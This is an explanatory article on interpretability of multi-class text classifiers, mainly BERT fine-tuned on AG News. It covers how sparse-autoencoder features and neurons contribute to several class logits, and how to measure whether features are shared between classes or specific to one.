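# Feature Polysemy in Multi-Class Text Classifiers: Features Shared Between Classes and What They Show

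## Background: how a fine-tuned classifier works and what counts as a feature

A multi-class text classifier assigns each text to one class from a fixed list, such as a news article to a section of the paper or a customer's message to a department. Many are transformer neural networks that first learn general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining) and then train further on texts labelled with the correct class (fine-tuning). To learn how a classifier reaches its decisions, researchers split its internal activity into features and examine which features are associated with each class. Often the same feature ranks near the top for two or more classes. It may represent something the classes have in common, but it may also be a mix of unrelated things or a by-product of the method used to find it.

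### The AG News dataset

The running example is AG News, a standard collection of short news items. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from 496,835 categorised articles from more than 2,000 news sources. They kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and only the title and short description of each article. Each class has 30,000 training articles and 1,900 test articles, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600.

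The classes are equal in size because of how the articles were sampled. An early version of the same paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists the raw category sizes, which range from 41,194 articles for Sci/Tech to 81,456 for World. Equal classes make features easier to study, since a feature cannot look like a World feature merely because World has more articles.

Classifying AG News articles is fairly easy, and old methods come close to new ones. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers trained on 10,000 of these articles. A naive Bayes model, which uses weighted counts of words and word pairs, got 89.1% of test articles right. DistilBERT, a small transformer, got 90.6%, and a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got 93.3%. A good deal of the evidence for each class is therefore in single words and short phrases, so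 we should expect many features to have fairly plain meanings.

With the full training set, the figures are higher. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured 94.4% for fine-tuned BERT and 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the better of two prompted chatbots. The five large language models that Sada and colleagues prompted scored between 83% and 89%. Small fine-tuned classifiers are also cheaper. Valdes Gonzalez put their cost at about $6 to $10 per million articles, compared with $276 or more for prompting.

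### From text to class scores

BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in 2018, is still the usual example. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token, CLS, in front. In the base version of BERT, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from the other positions in the text into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state.

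In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. The CLS position serves only the second of these tasks, and Devlin and colleagues warn that its vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning turns it into one. The only new weights are those of a linear output layer with one row per class, which for AG News means 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers. If $h$ is the final hidden state at the CLS position, the output layer gives each class $c$ a raw score, the logit:

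$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the row of weights for that class and $b_c$ is a constant, which some versions leave out. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}}$$

For an article about a games-console maker's quarterly profits, the classifier might produce logits of 0.5 for World, −1 for Sports, 3 for Business and 2 for Sci/Tech. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 5.6%, 1.2%, 68.1% and 25.1%, so the classifier predicts Business. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

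Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the correct class. The loss is 0.38 if the article's label is Business and 1.38 if it is Sci/Tech. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With Business as the label, training pushes the Business logit up with a strength of 0.32, the Sci/Tech logit down with a strength of 0.25, and the Sports logit down with a strength of only 0.01. The largest adjustments therefore help separate classes that the model still confuses. Devlin and colleagues update all of BERT's parameters during fine-tuning, so the features inside the model can change along with the scores.

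Decoder models such as GPT need a different summary vector, but the formulas stay the same. Each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The clinical classifier in *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026) therefore feeds the hidden state of the last non-padding token to the output layer.

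Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, did the same with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, training only the output layer and some small added matrices. On AG News, their models reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.92 to 0.93, apart from one run that failed to converge. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens instead changed the scores by only about 0.01 on two sets of patents.

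The choice of summary vector is thus partly a convention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes CLS as a bottleneck because other tokens and earlier layers hold useful information that is lost in the CLS vector. A feature found at the position of one word in the article may therefore be missing from the vector used to predict the class.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

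There is no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, prefer to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they don't insist on it. Both definitions assume that a feature has a single meaning. A looser definition works better for studying shared features. It counts any internal quantity of a model as a feature if one treats it as a unit of analysis, and leaves whether it has one meaning, several or none as a question to investigate.

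The simplest candidate for a feature is the neuron. In a transformer, this usually means one unit of a feed-forward network, read just after the activation function, the step that makes the network non-linear. BERT's base version has 3,072 of them per layer. Elhage and colleagues use the word only for coordinates that the architecture makes special, as an activation function does. By their definition, the 768 coordinates of the hidden state aren't neurons, because one could transform them with an invertible matrix and reverse the transformation in the weights that follow without changing the model's output.

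A direction is a more general kind of feature. A vector $v$ in the space of hidden states defines it, and its value for a text is the dot product $v \cdot h$. A researcher can get $v$ by training a probe (a simple classifier that detects one property from the model's activations) or by subtracting the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of another. Each row $w_c$ of the output layer is also a direction, and moving $h$ along the Business row raises the Business logit.

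Probes and averages find only what the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what to look for. It is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large learned set. In the form that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) gives, the encoder first computes a provisional activation for every feature:

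$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. The TopK rule then keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

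Finally the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from what is left:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each SAE feature consists of an activation $z_j$, which differs from text to text, and a fixed direction $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix. Training adjusts all the weights to make the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small.

Suppose five features have provisional activations of 0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0.9, and $K$ is 2. The final activations are 0, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The last feature ends at zero although its provisional activation was 0.9, so a zero can mean either that a feature was absent or only that others were stronger.

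Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed the rule for image data in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It replaced a penalty on the size of activations, which kept few features active but also shrank the activations that remained.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a BERT model fine-tuned on AG News. They set $K$ to 8, so eight features are active on any token. The features they found include one for sports statistics, one for Nintendo's Wii and DS consoles, and one for hostages.

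They ran the SAE on every token. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, ran theirs only on the position that summarises the text, which gives one set of activations per article. They also trained a small classifier jointly with their SAE to steer the SAE towards features that matter for the task. A standard SAE is trained without class labels, so any link between one of its features and a class has to be measured afterwards.

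### Polysemantic features and superposition

A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. SAEs are meant to produce features with fewer unrelated meanings, and often do, but how polysemantic a feature appears depends on how weak an activation one counts. Kerrigan and colleagues show an SAE feature whose strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle, but which also responds more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

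The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

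Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31 although both neighbours are inactive. The other two readings are −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. A little interference is tolerable if features seldom occur together, but the errors can add up when several do. Real hidden states have room for far more features because they have many more dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

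*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. One would then expect an AG News classifier to give "this is a match report" a clean direction more readily than "this mentions a Nintendo DS".

Polysemanticity can arise without superposition, so Gurnee and colleagues' description of it as a consequence of superposition is too strong as a general rule. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample that resembles a four-class classifier. In it, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different output. If the neuron turns on for A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it turns on for both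 A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Cross-entropy training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. A hidden state with 768 dimensions is far less constrained than one neuron, so the example proves that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is in BERT.

### Shared between classes, or polysemantic?

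The neuron that turns on for both A and B has two unrelated meanings and also serves two outputs. It is easy to run these together, and they are different properties. A class-shared feature is one that ranks among the top $k$ for two or more classes under a stated measure, such as average activation or effect on the logit. (This $k$ is the length of a ranking, and has nothing to do with the $K$ of the TopK rule.) A class-specific feature makes the top $k$ for one class only. Both terms describe how a feature relates to the classifier's outputs. "Polysemantic" describes what the feature responds to in the text, and either property can occur without the other, as four invented AG News features show:

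| | One meaning | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Class-specific** | Final scores of matches (Sports) | Hostage-taking, and the byline of a news agency whose stories happen to be nearly all World (World) |
| **Class-shared** | Launches of new consumer gadgets (Business and Sci/Tech) | Penalty kicks, and the price of crude oil (Sports and Business) |

A ranking of features by class can separate the top row from the bottom row, but separating the columns requires reading the texts that activate each feature. Even then, some cases are hard to place, such as faceted features, which respond to several different things with a common meaning. The gadget feature would suggest that the classifier represents some common ground between Business and Sci/Tech, while the feature for penalty kicks and oil prices would not suggest this about Sports and Business. Both features rank high for two classes,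 so the ranking alone can't show whether the classifier represents something the classes have in common.

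## How one feature can raise the scores of several classes

A classifier's output layer has a row of weights for each class, and all the rows act on the same hidden state. A feature in that hidden state therefore changes every class's score, but by different amounts. It can rank near the top for one class or for several, depending on how those amounts compare.

### A feature's contribution to each class

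The arithmetic is simplest when nothing lies between the hidden state and the output layer, as in the BERT classifier that *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes. Suppose an SAE rewrites the final hidden state $h$ as a sum of features. It never does so perfectly, so let $e$ be the part it misses:

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

Putting this into the formula for the logit gives

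$$\ell_c = \sum_j z_j\,(d_j \cdot w_c) + w_c \cdot (b_{\text{dec}} + e) + b_c$$

Each feature has its own term in the sum, and that term is its contribution to class $c$:

$$\Delta_{j,c} = z_j\,(d_j \cdot w_c)$$

A feature's contribution to a class's score is the feature's activation times the dot product of its direction with the class's weight vector. The activation varies from text to text, but the dot product is fixed after training. If the feature is a single coordinate of the hidden state, its contribution is the coordinate's value times the matching entry in the class's weight vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) derives the same split for the effect of one feature on another in a later layer.

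Say a feature's dot products with the World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech rows are 0, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.9. At an activation of 2, it adds 0, −1, 2.0 and 1.8 to the four logits, and at an activation of 4, it adds twice as much. Labelling it "a Business feature" leaves out its effects on the other three classes. Because SAE activations are never negative, the order of the four effects is the same in every text that activates the feature. The projection onto a probe direction or a coordinate of the hidden state can be negative, which reverses the order.

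The error term $e$ also contributes to the logits, sometimes significantly. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did similar accounting for language models, whose output layer has one row per vocabulary token instead of one per class. They split the rows, rather than the hidden state, into features, so one feature can contribute to the scores of many tokens. For a prompt about a programmer who reproduced a crash "and filed a", the logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the error contributed −0.06. The error was unusually small in this example. Over 8,009 such differences in six models, the median error was 10.1%, and in about 7% of cases the features alone favoured the wrong token.

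### When further layers lie in between

The formula is no longer exact if the classifier processes the hidden state further before scoring the classes. In the design that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes, for instance, the CLS vector first passes through a small network of fully connected layers. A feature's effect then depends on which other features are active. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the input of a unit that applies tanh, a function that levels off at 1. The unit's output rises by 0.76 if the input was 0, but by only 0.03 if other features had already brought the input to 2.

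Many decoder models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer, so a feature that only makes the hidden state longer has no effect on the logits, even though its dot product with a class's weights may be nonzero. *READ* (2026) found that, in a video model, 32–44% of a class's weight direction lay along the hidden state and therefore had no influence. BERT's last normalisation comes before the final hidden state, so the formula avoids this problem for an SAE trained on that state.

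Features from earlier layers also have to pass through attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) record the attention patterns and normalisation factors for one prompt and hold them constant, so that a feature's effect is again its activation times a weight. These weights are valid only for that prompt. Approximating the effect with gradients takes less computation, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* for cases where the SAE and the classifier are at different layers.

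Classes can still share a feature when there are layers between the feature and the class scores. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found a group of features that raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports together. Another group raised the logit of basketball and lowered that of football. In each text, a feature still has one effect per class, but the layers in between can make those effects differ from text to text. A feature that favours both Business and Sci/Tech in one article might favour only one of them in the next.

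### Only differences between classes count

Large contributions to several logits don't always do anything, because softmax ignores any amount $a$ that a feature adds equally to all of them:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_c + a}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'} + a}} = \frac{e^a\, e^{\ell_c}}{e^a \sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}} = p_c$$

*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) also proves the converse, that adding the same number to every logit is the only change to the logits that leaves every probability the same. This is because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the probabilities stay the same, so do these differences, which means every logit must have changed by the same amount.

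A feature that adds 3 to all four AG News logits could therefore rank at the top for every class by raw contribution, and removing it would not change a single prediction. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, deals with this by subtracting the mean over classes from the weights. The later version, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), subtracts the mean from the contributions. With $C$ classes, the relative contribution is

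$$\Delta'_{j,c} = \Delta_{j,c} - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c'} \Delta_{j,c'}$$

Cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so changing the mean logit does not change the loss either. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) therefore omits the mean from its equations describing training. Because the loss does not penalize a large common part in a feature's contributions, there is little reason to trust a ranking that includes it.

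### The company-and-product feature

As a test case, suppose a feature responds to "a company and its technology product" and contributes 0, −1, 2.0 and 1.8 to the scores of four classes. Its mean contribution is 0.7.

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit | 0 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Relative to the mean | −0.7 | −1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Probability, if all four logits were equal before | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

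The feature adds nothing to the World logit, yet the probability of World drops from 0.25 to 0.07 because the other logits change. The combined probability of Business and Sci/Tech rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The feature barely distinguishes between those two classes. The difference of 0.2 in their logits makes Business 1.2 times as likely as Sci/Tech, while Business is 20 times as likely as Sports.

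Other features have to decide between the classes that a shared feature supports. Suppose the article also activates a feature for processor speeds, which adds 1 to the Sci/Tech logit and nothing to the others. Alone, this feature would give Sci/Tech a probability of 48% and each of the other classes 17%. With both features active, Sci/Tech gets 65%, Business 29%, and World and Sports about 5% between them. The shared feature is mostly responsible for ruling out World and Sports, and the processor-speed feature puts Sci/Tech ahead of Business.

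A feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. If the classifier had already given Business and Sci/Tech 49% each, adding the company-and-product feature would raise the Sci/Tech logit by 1.8 but lower the Sci/Tech probability to 45%, because the Business logit would rise slightly more and World and Sports have almost no probability left to lose. The feature's rank for Sci/Tech can therefore depend on whether a researcher measures logits or probabilities.

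In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an expert examined a BERT model with 94.79% accuracy on AG News and found that it confused Business and Sci/Tech more than any other pair. The model mislabelled Business articles as Sci/Tech more often than the reverse, and many of those articles were about technology companies. This fits a shared company-and-product feature but doesn't establish that BERT has one. Some of those articles could reasonably belong in either section.

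Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing such a feature in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They studied single coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons, in a Llama model prompted rather than fine-tuned on AG News. Neuron 2587 has values typical of Business articles on stories about brokerages and company earnings, and values at the upper end of its range on stories about Arm's purchase of a chip designer and Oracle's database sales. Neuron 1525, which is mainly associated with Sci/Tech, shows the opposite pattern, with middle values on stories about microprocessors and top values on stories about Wi-Fi subscription plans. These are a few selected examples, so they are little evidence of how common such neurons are.

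### Why sharing is to be expected

A simple count suggests that features shared between classes should be common. Suppose each feature only divides the $C$ classes into two groups and favours one group over the other. Each class can go in either group, which gives $2^C$ arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, and one of the remaining divisions puts every class in the same group. This leaves $2^{C-1} - 1$ useful splits, the count given in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995).

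Four classes can be split into two groups in seven ways. Four of these splits set one class against the other three. The remaining three put two classes on each side: World and Sports against Business and Sci/Tech (roughly what the company-and-product feature does), World and Business against Sports and Sci/Tech, and World and Sci/Tech against Sports and Business. Even a split that singles out one class can produce sharing, since a feature that counts against Sports favours the other three relative to the mean. Counting both directions of each split gives 14 patterns, of which only four favour exactly one class. With ten classes there are 511 splits, of which ten single out one class.

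Dividing three classes into two groups leaves one class on its own, so a feature can favour two classes only by counting against the third. With two classes, a feature cannot favour both. If it adds $a$ to one logit and $b$ to the other, its contributions relative to their mean are $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which have opposite signs unless both are zero.

This helps explain a result from Haider and colleagues, who selected the 30% of neurons in a GPT-2 model with the largest average absolute activation for each class. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. They call the shared neurons polysemantic, though in the terms used here they are class-shared under an activation measure. These neurons have large activations for both kinds of review, but they can't favour both classes relative to each other.

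Counting splits shows that a feature tied to a single class is a special case, but it doesn't give the probability that training will find any particular split. Sharing can also be useful. In Dietterich and Bakiri's example of handwritten digits, "contains a vertical line" is true of 1, 4 and 5 and helps to recognise all three. They trained a separate two-way classifier on each of several splits and chose the class whose pattern of answers fitted best. With all seven splits of four classes, any two classes differ in four answers, so the system can recover from one wrong answer. With one classifier per class, they differ in only two, which is too few to recover from any error. Dietterich and Bakiri's method improved accuracy for both decision trees and neural networks on a variety of tasks. But they chose the splits in advance, whereas a fine-tuned transformer would have to learn them.

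There is also a limit on how many independent effects features can have. Relative contributions add up to zero, so for four classes any three of them determine the fourth. In general, the relative scores of $C$ classes need only $C - 1$ dimensions. The company-and-product feature, for example, breaks down into three contrasts:

$$(-0.7,\ -1.7,\ 1.3,\ 1.1) = 1.2\,(-1,-1,1,1) + 0.5\,(1,-1,0,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,1,-1)$$

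The largest number, 1.2, measures how strongly the feature favours Business and Sci/Tech over World and Sports. The other two measure how strongly it favours one class over the other within each pair. Three such numbers describe the direct effect of any feature on an AG News prediction, whether the model has 768 coordinates or an SAE supplies 6,144 features. Many features must therefore have similar effects. This means the classifier doesn't need a separate dimension for each class, although the features could still all be class-specific rather than shared.

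### Salient neurons in fine-tuned BERT

An early experiment gives an idea of how few dimensions are enough in practice. In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, Matton and de Oliveira (2019) fine-tuned BERT on AG News, on IMDB film reviews and on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. They then trained a new softmax classifier on only a few of the 768 coordinates of the CLS vector. They chose the best coordinate by cross-validation on the training set, then added others greedily, one at a time. They call the chosen coordinates salient neurons.

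| Test accuracy | IMDB (2 classes) | AG News (4) | DBpedia (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron before fine-tuning | 67.0% | 43.5% | 17.67% |
| Best neuron after fine-tuning | 93.7% | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| As many neurons as classes, after fine-tuning | 93.7% | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| All 768 after fine-tuning | 93.7% | 94.7% | 99.33% |

AG News has four equally common classes, so a classifier that only ever predicted two of them could get at most 50% right, and one that predicted three could get at most 75%. The best neuron reaches 83.6%, so it must carry information that helps to tell all four classes apart. By the same reasoning, the best DBpedia neuron has to distinguish at least nine of the 14 classes.

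A single neuron can separate four classes even when it is shared between some of them. If the neuron's value is $x$, the logit for class $c$ is $a_c x + b_c$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Suppose the slopes $a_c$ are −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the constants $b_c$ are 0, 4, 4 and 0. The first class wins when $x$ is below −2, the second between −2 and 0, the third between 0 and 2, and the fourth above 2. The neuron is class-shared because increasing $x$ raises the logits of both the third and fourth classes relative to the mean logit.

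Matton and de Oliveira suspected, "without substantive testing", that fine-tuning compresses the CLS vector to about as many dimensions as there are classes. They compared how much of the variance each principal component (the directions along which the vectors vary most) explained before and after fine-tuning. The share grew or held steady for the first component on IMDB, the first four on AG News and the first 13 on DBpedia, and shrank for the next component in each case. This count is one less than the number of classes ($C - 1$) for IMDB and DBpedia, and equals the number of classes for AG News.

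These accuracies come from newly trained classifiers, so they show that a neuron carries the information but not that the original output layer depends on it. The information is also highly redundant, since about 7% of the neurons on IMDB each reached an accuracy above 93% on their own.

Later work partly supports this picture. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks and tried to classify texts with a threshold on the single coordinate that varied most. This lowered accuracy by an average of 2.85% for GPT-2 but 16.33% for BERT. BERT also had coordinates that worked well, but they weren't the ones that varied most. On one task, using the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance lowered accuracy by only 0.56%.

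Haider and colleagues returned to AG News with a fine-tuned GPT-2 and found neurons that ranked in the top 5% by average absolute activation for all four classes. In one of these, neuron 480, the classes had partly separate ranges of values. In another, neuron 675, the four ranges overlapped completely, so its value could not tell the classes apart.

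## Detecting shared features from activations

Calculating a feature's contribution to each logit requires the classifier's weights and often an approximation for the layers in between. An easier method is to run the classifier on a set of articles, record each feature's activations, and compare them across classes. This does not show whether the classifier uses the feature, but most measures of sharing take only a line or two of arithmetic. Some count texts and others average activations, so a feature can look shared under one measure and class-specific under another.

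### Counting the texts that activate a feature

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, which counts the texts that activate each feature. A text activates a feature if the feature is active on at least one of the text's tokens. For each feature in their AG News SAE, they sort these texts into a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted classes. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by the percentage of their activating texts that have both. Either label can also be "Any", or "Different", which means any class except the other one chosen. For instance, choosing Sports as the predicted label and Any as the true label ranks features by the percentage of their activating texts that the model classifies as Sports.

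Suppose the company-and-product feature fires on 1,000 articles, and the model assigns 40 of them to World, none to Sports, 510 to Business and 450 to Sci/Tech. The matrix shows that Business and Sci/Tech share this feature, but the rankings probably would not. A feature's percentages for the four classes add up to 100, so it can't exceed 50% for two of them. If at least 20 features exceed 50% for Business and at least 20 do so for Sci/Tech, which is very likely with 6,144 features, the two top-20 lists can't share any features. One can instead search the matrices for features with two large columns, or rank features by the percentage of each class's articles that activate them, which can be high for several classes at once.

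Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who work on interpretability. Each explored the AG News model for 30 minutes and then gave feedback. The students found the rankings helpful and mostly clear, and their usability scores averaged 79 out of 100, which corresponds to "good" on a standard scale. However, some features made no sense to them or didn't respond as expected to test sentences. They also wanted to read whole articles instead of snippets, partly because they could not tell from a snippet whether the model or the label was wrong. A pilot of this size is useful for improving the tool, but it does not test whether the rankings find the features that matter to the classifier.

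Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the rankings. First, a weak activation counts as much as a strong one, although weak activations tend to be noisier. SAEfarer partly compensates for this with a heat map that groups texts by the feature's highest activation and shows the model's average probability for each class in each group. Second, the rankings are correlational, so a feature can fire mostly on Business articles without affecting the Business score.

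### Predicted or true labels

The choice between predicted and true labels matters most for articles on the border between two classes. For example, a feature might fire on 100 articles about the earnings of technology companies. The model predicts Business for all of them, but 40 are labeled Sci/Tech. The feature is then specific to Business when articles are grouped by predicted label, but 60% Business and 40% Sci/Tech when they are grouped by true label. A classifier with 94% accuracy disagrees with the labels on only 6% of articles, but those articles may be concentrated in a few features like this one.

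Predicted labels are better for studying how the classifier organises its classes. True labels show how the feature relates to the categories the news sources gave their articles, including any labelling mistakes. Computing results with both is useful because a large gap between the two points to features involved in errors.

Predicted labels record only the most probable class, so a feature with nearly equal effects on two classes can look specific to one. For example, when the company-and-product feature was the only evidence, the classifier gave Business a probability of 50% and Sci/Tech 41%, but an article like that counts entirely towards Business. Averaging the predicted probabilities, as in SAEfarer's heat map, avoids this problem.

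A third option is to keep only the texts that the model classifies correctly, so that the two labels always agree. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this with an image classifier and kept 721,536 of about 1.3 million images. On AG News, this would remove only about 6% of articles, but many of them would be the borderline cases in which shared features are most interesting.

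### Averaging activations by class

Averages take the strength of activations into account. Let $\bar z_{j,c}$ be the mean activation of feature $j$ on the texts of class $c$, and $\bar z_j$ its mean activation on all texts. Le Bail and colleagues divide the first by the second to get a normalised class score:

$$s_{j,c} = \frac{\bar z_{j,c}}{\bar z_j}$$

A score of 1 means the feature is as active on the class as on texts in general. With four classes of equal size, the highest possible score is 4, which a feature gets if it fires on only one class. If the company-and-product feature has mean activations of 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 for World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, its overall mean is 0.45 and its scores are 0.22, 0, 2.0 and 1.78.

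Le Bail and colleagues then assign each feature to the class with the highest score. The company-and-product feature therefore counts as a Business feature, just like one that never fires outside Business. They needed one group of features per class for a later experiment, but this assignment hides all sharing. Their plots retain more information by drawing each feature as a circle coloured in proportion to its class scores.

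Class-independence comes from work on image classifiers that people can interpret. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, designed a model in which each class depends on about five features, and each feature is meant to represent something that several classes have in common. To check whether the features were general, they calculated how much of each feature's total activation fell on each class. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on example $i$, and $m_j$ is its lowest activation on any example, the share for class $c$ is

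$$\varphi_{j,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in c} (z_{ij} - m_j)}{\sum_{i} (z_{ij} - m_j)}$$

A feature's class-independence is 1 minus its largest class share, and the reported value is the average over all features. The company-and-product feature has shares of 0.06, 0, 0.5 and 0.44, so its class-independence is 0.5. The maximum, reached when all shares are equal, is 0.75 with four classes and 0.995 with 200, so values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

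The class selectivity index is older. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience, where researchers use similar indices to describe the responses of brain cells. It compares the class with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average over the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

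The selectivity index is 0 if the mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the feature is active for only one class. For the company-and-product feature, $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.9 and the other three classes average 0.3, so selectivity is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

Both measures need care with neurons or directions that can take negative values. If the top class averages 0.9 and the others average −0.5, the selectivity index is 3.5, although its scale runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lowest activation, as in class-independence, prevents this but makes the result depend on a single extreme text. If one article out of thousands had an activation of −1, the class means of the company-and-product feature would hardly change, but subtracting −1 would turn them into 1.1, 1, 1.9 and 1.8 and raise class-independence from 0.5 to 0.67. SAE features avoid both problems because their activations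 are never negative and are zero on most texts.

### What a single number loses

A second feature responds to sums of money. It activates often on Business articles and occasionally on articles in the other three classes, with a mean activation of 0.9 for Business and 0.3 for each of the others.

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Class-independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
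| **Company and product** | | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | | |
| Normalised class score | 0.22 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.78 | | |
| **Sums of money** | | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | | |
| Normalised class score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.67 | | |

The two features have the same highest class score, the same class-independence and the same selectivity, although two classes share the first and the second mainly favours one. This isn't a coincidence. With $C$ equal classes and a lowest activation of zero, a feature whose largest share is $\varphi$ has a top class score of $C\varphi$ and a selectivity of

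$$\frac{C\varphi - 1}{(C-2)\varphi + 1}$$

Any one of these numbers therefore determines the others. They depend only on how the top class compares with the rest combined, so they don't show how activation is distributed among the rest, which determines whether the feature is shared. The simplest remedy is to look also at the second-highest class, whose mean activation is 89% of the highest for the company-and-product feature and 33% for the sums-of-money feature. Counting the classes with a score above 1 also works here, giving two for the first feature and one for the second.

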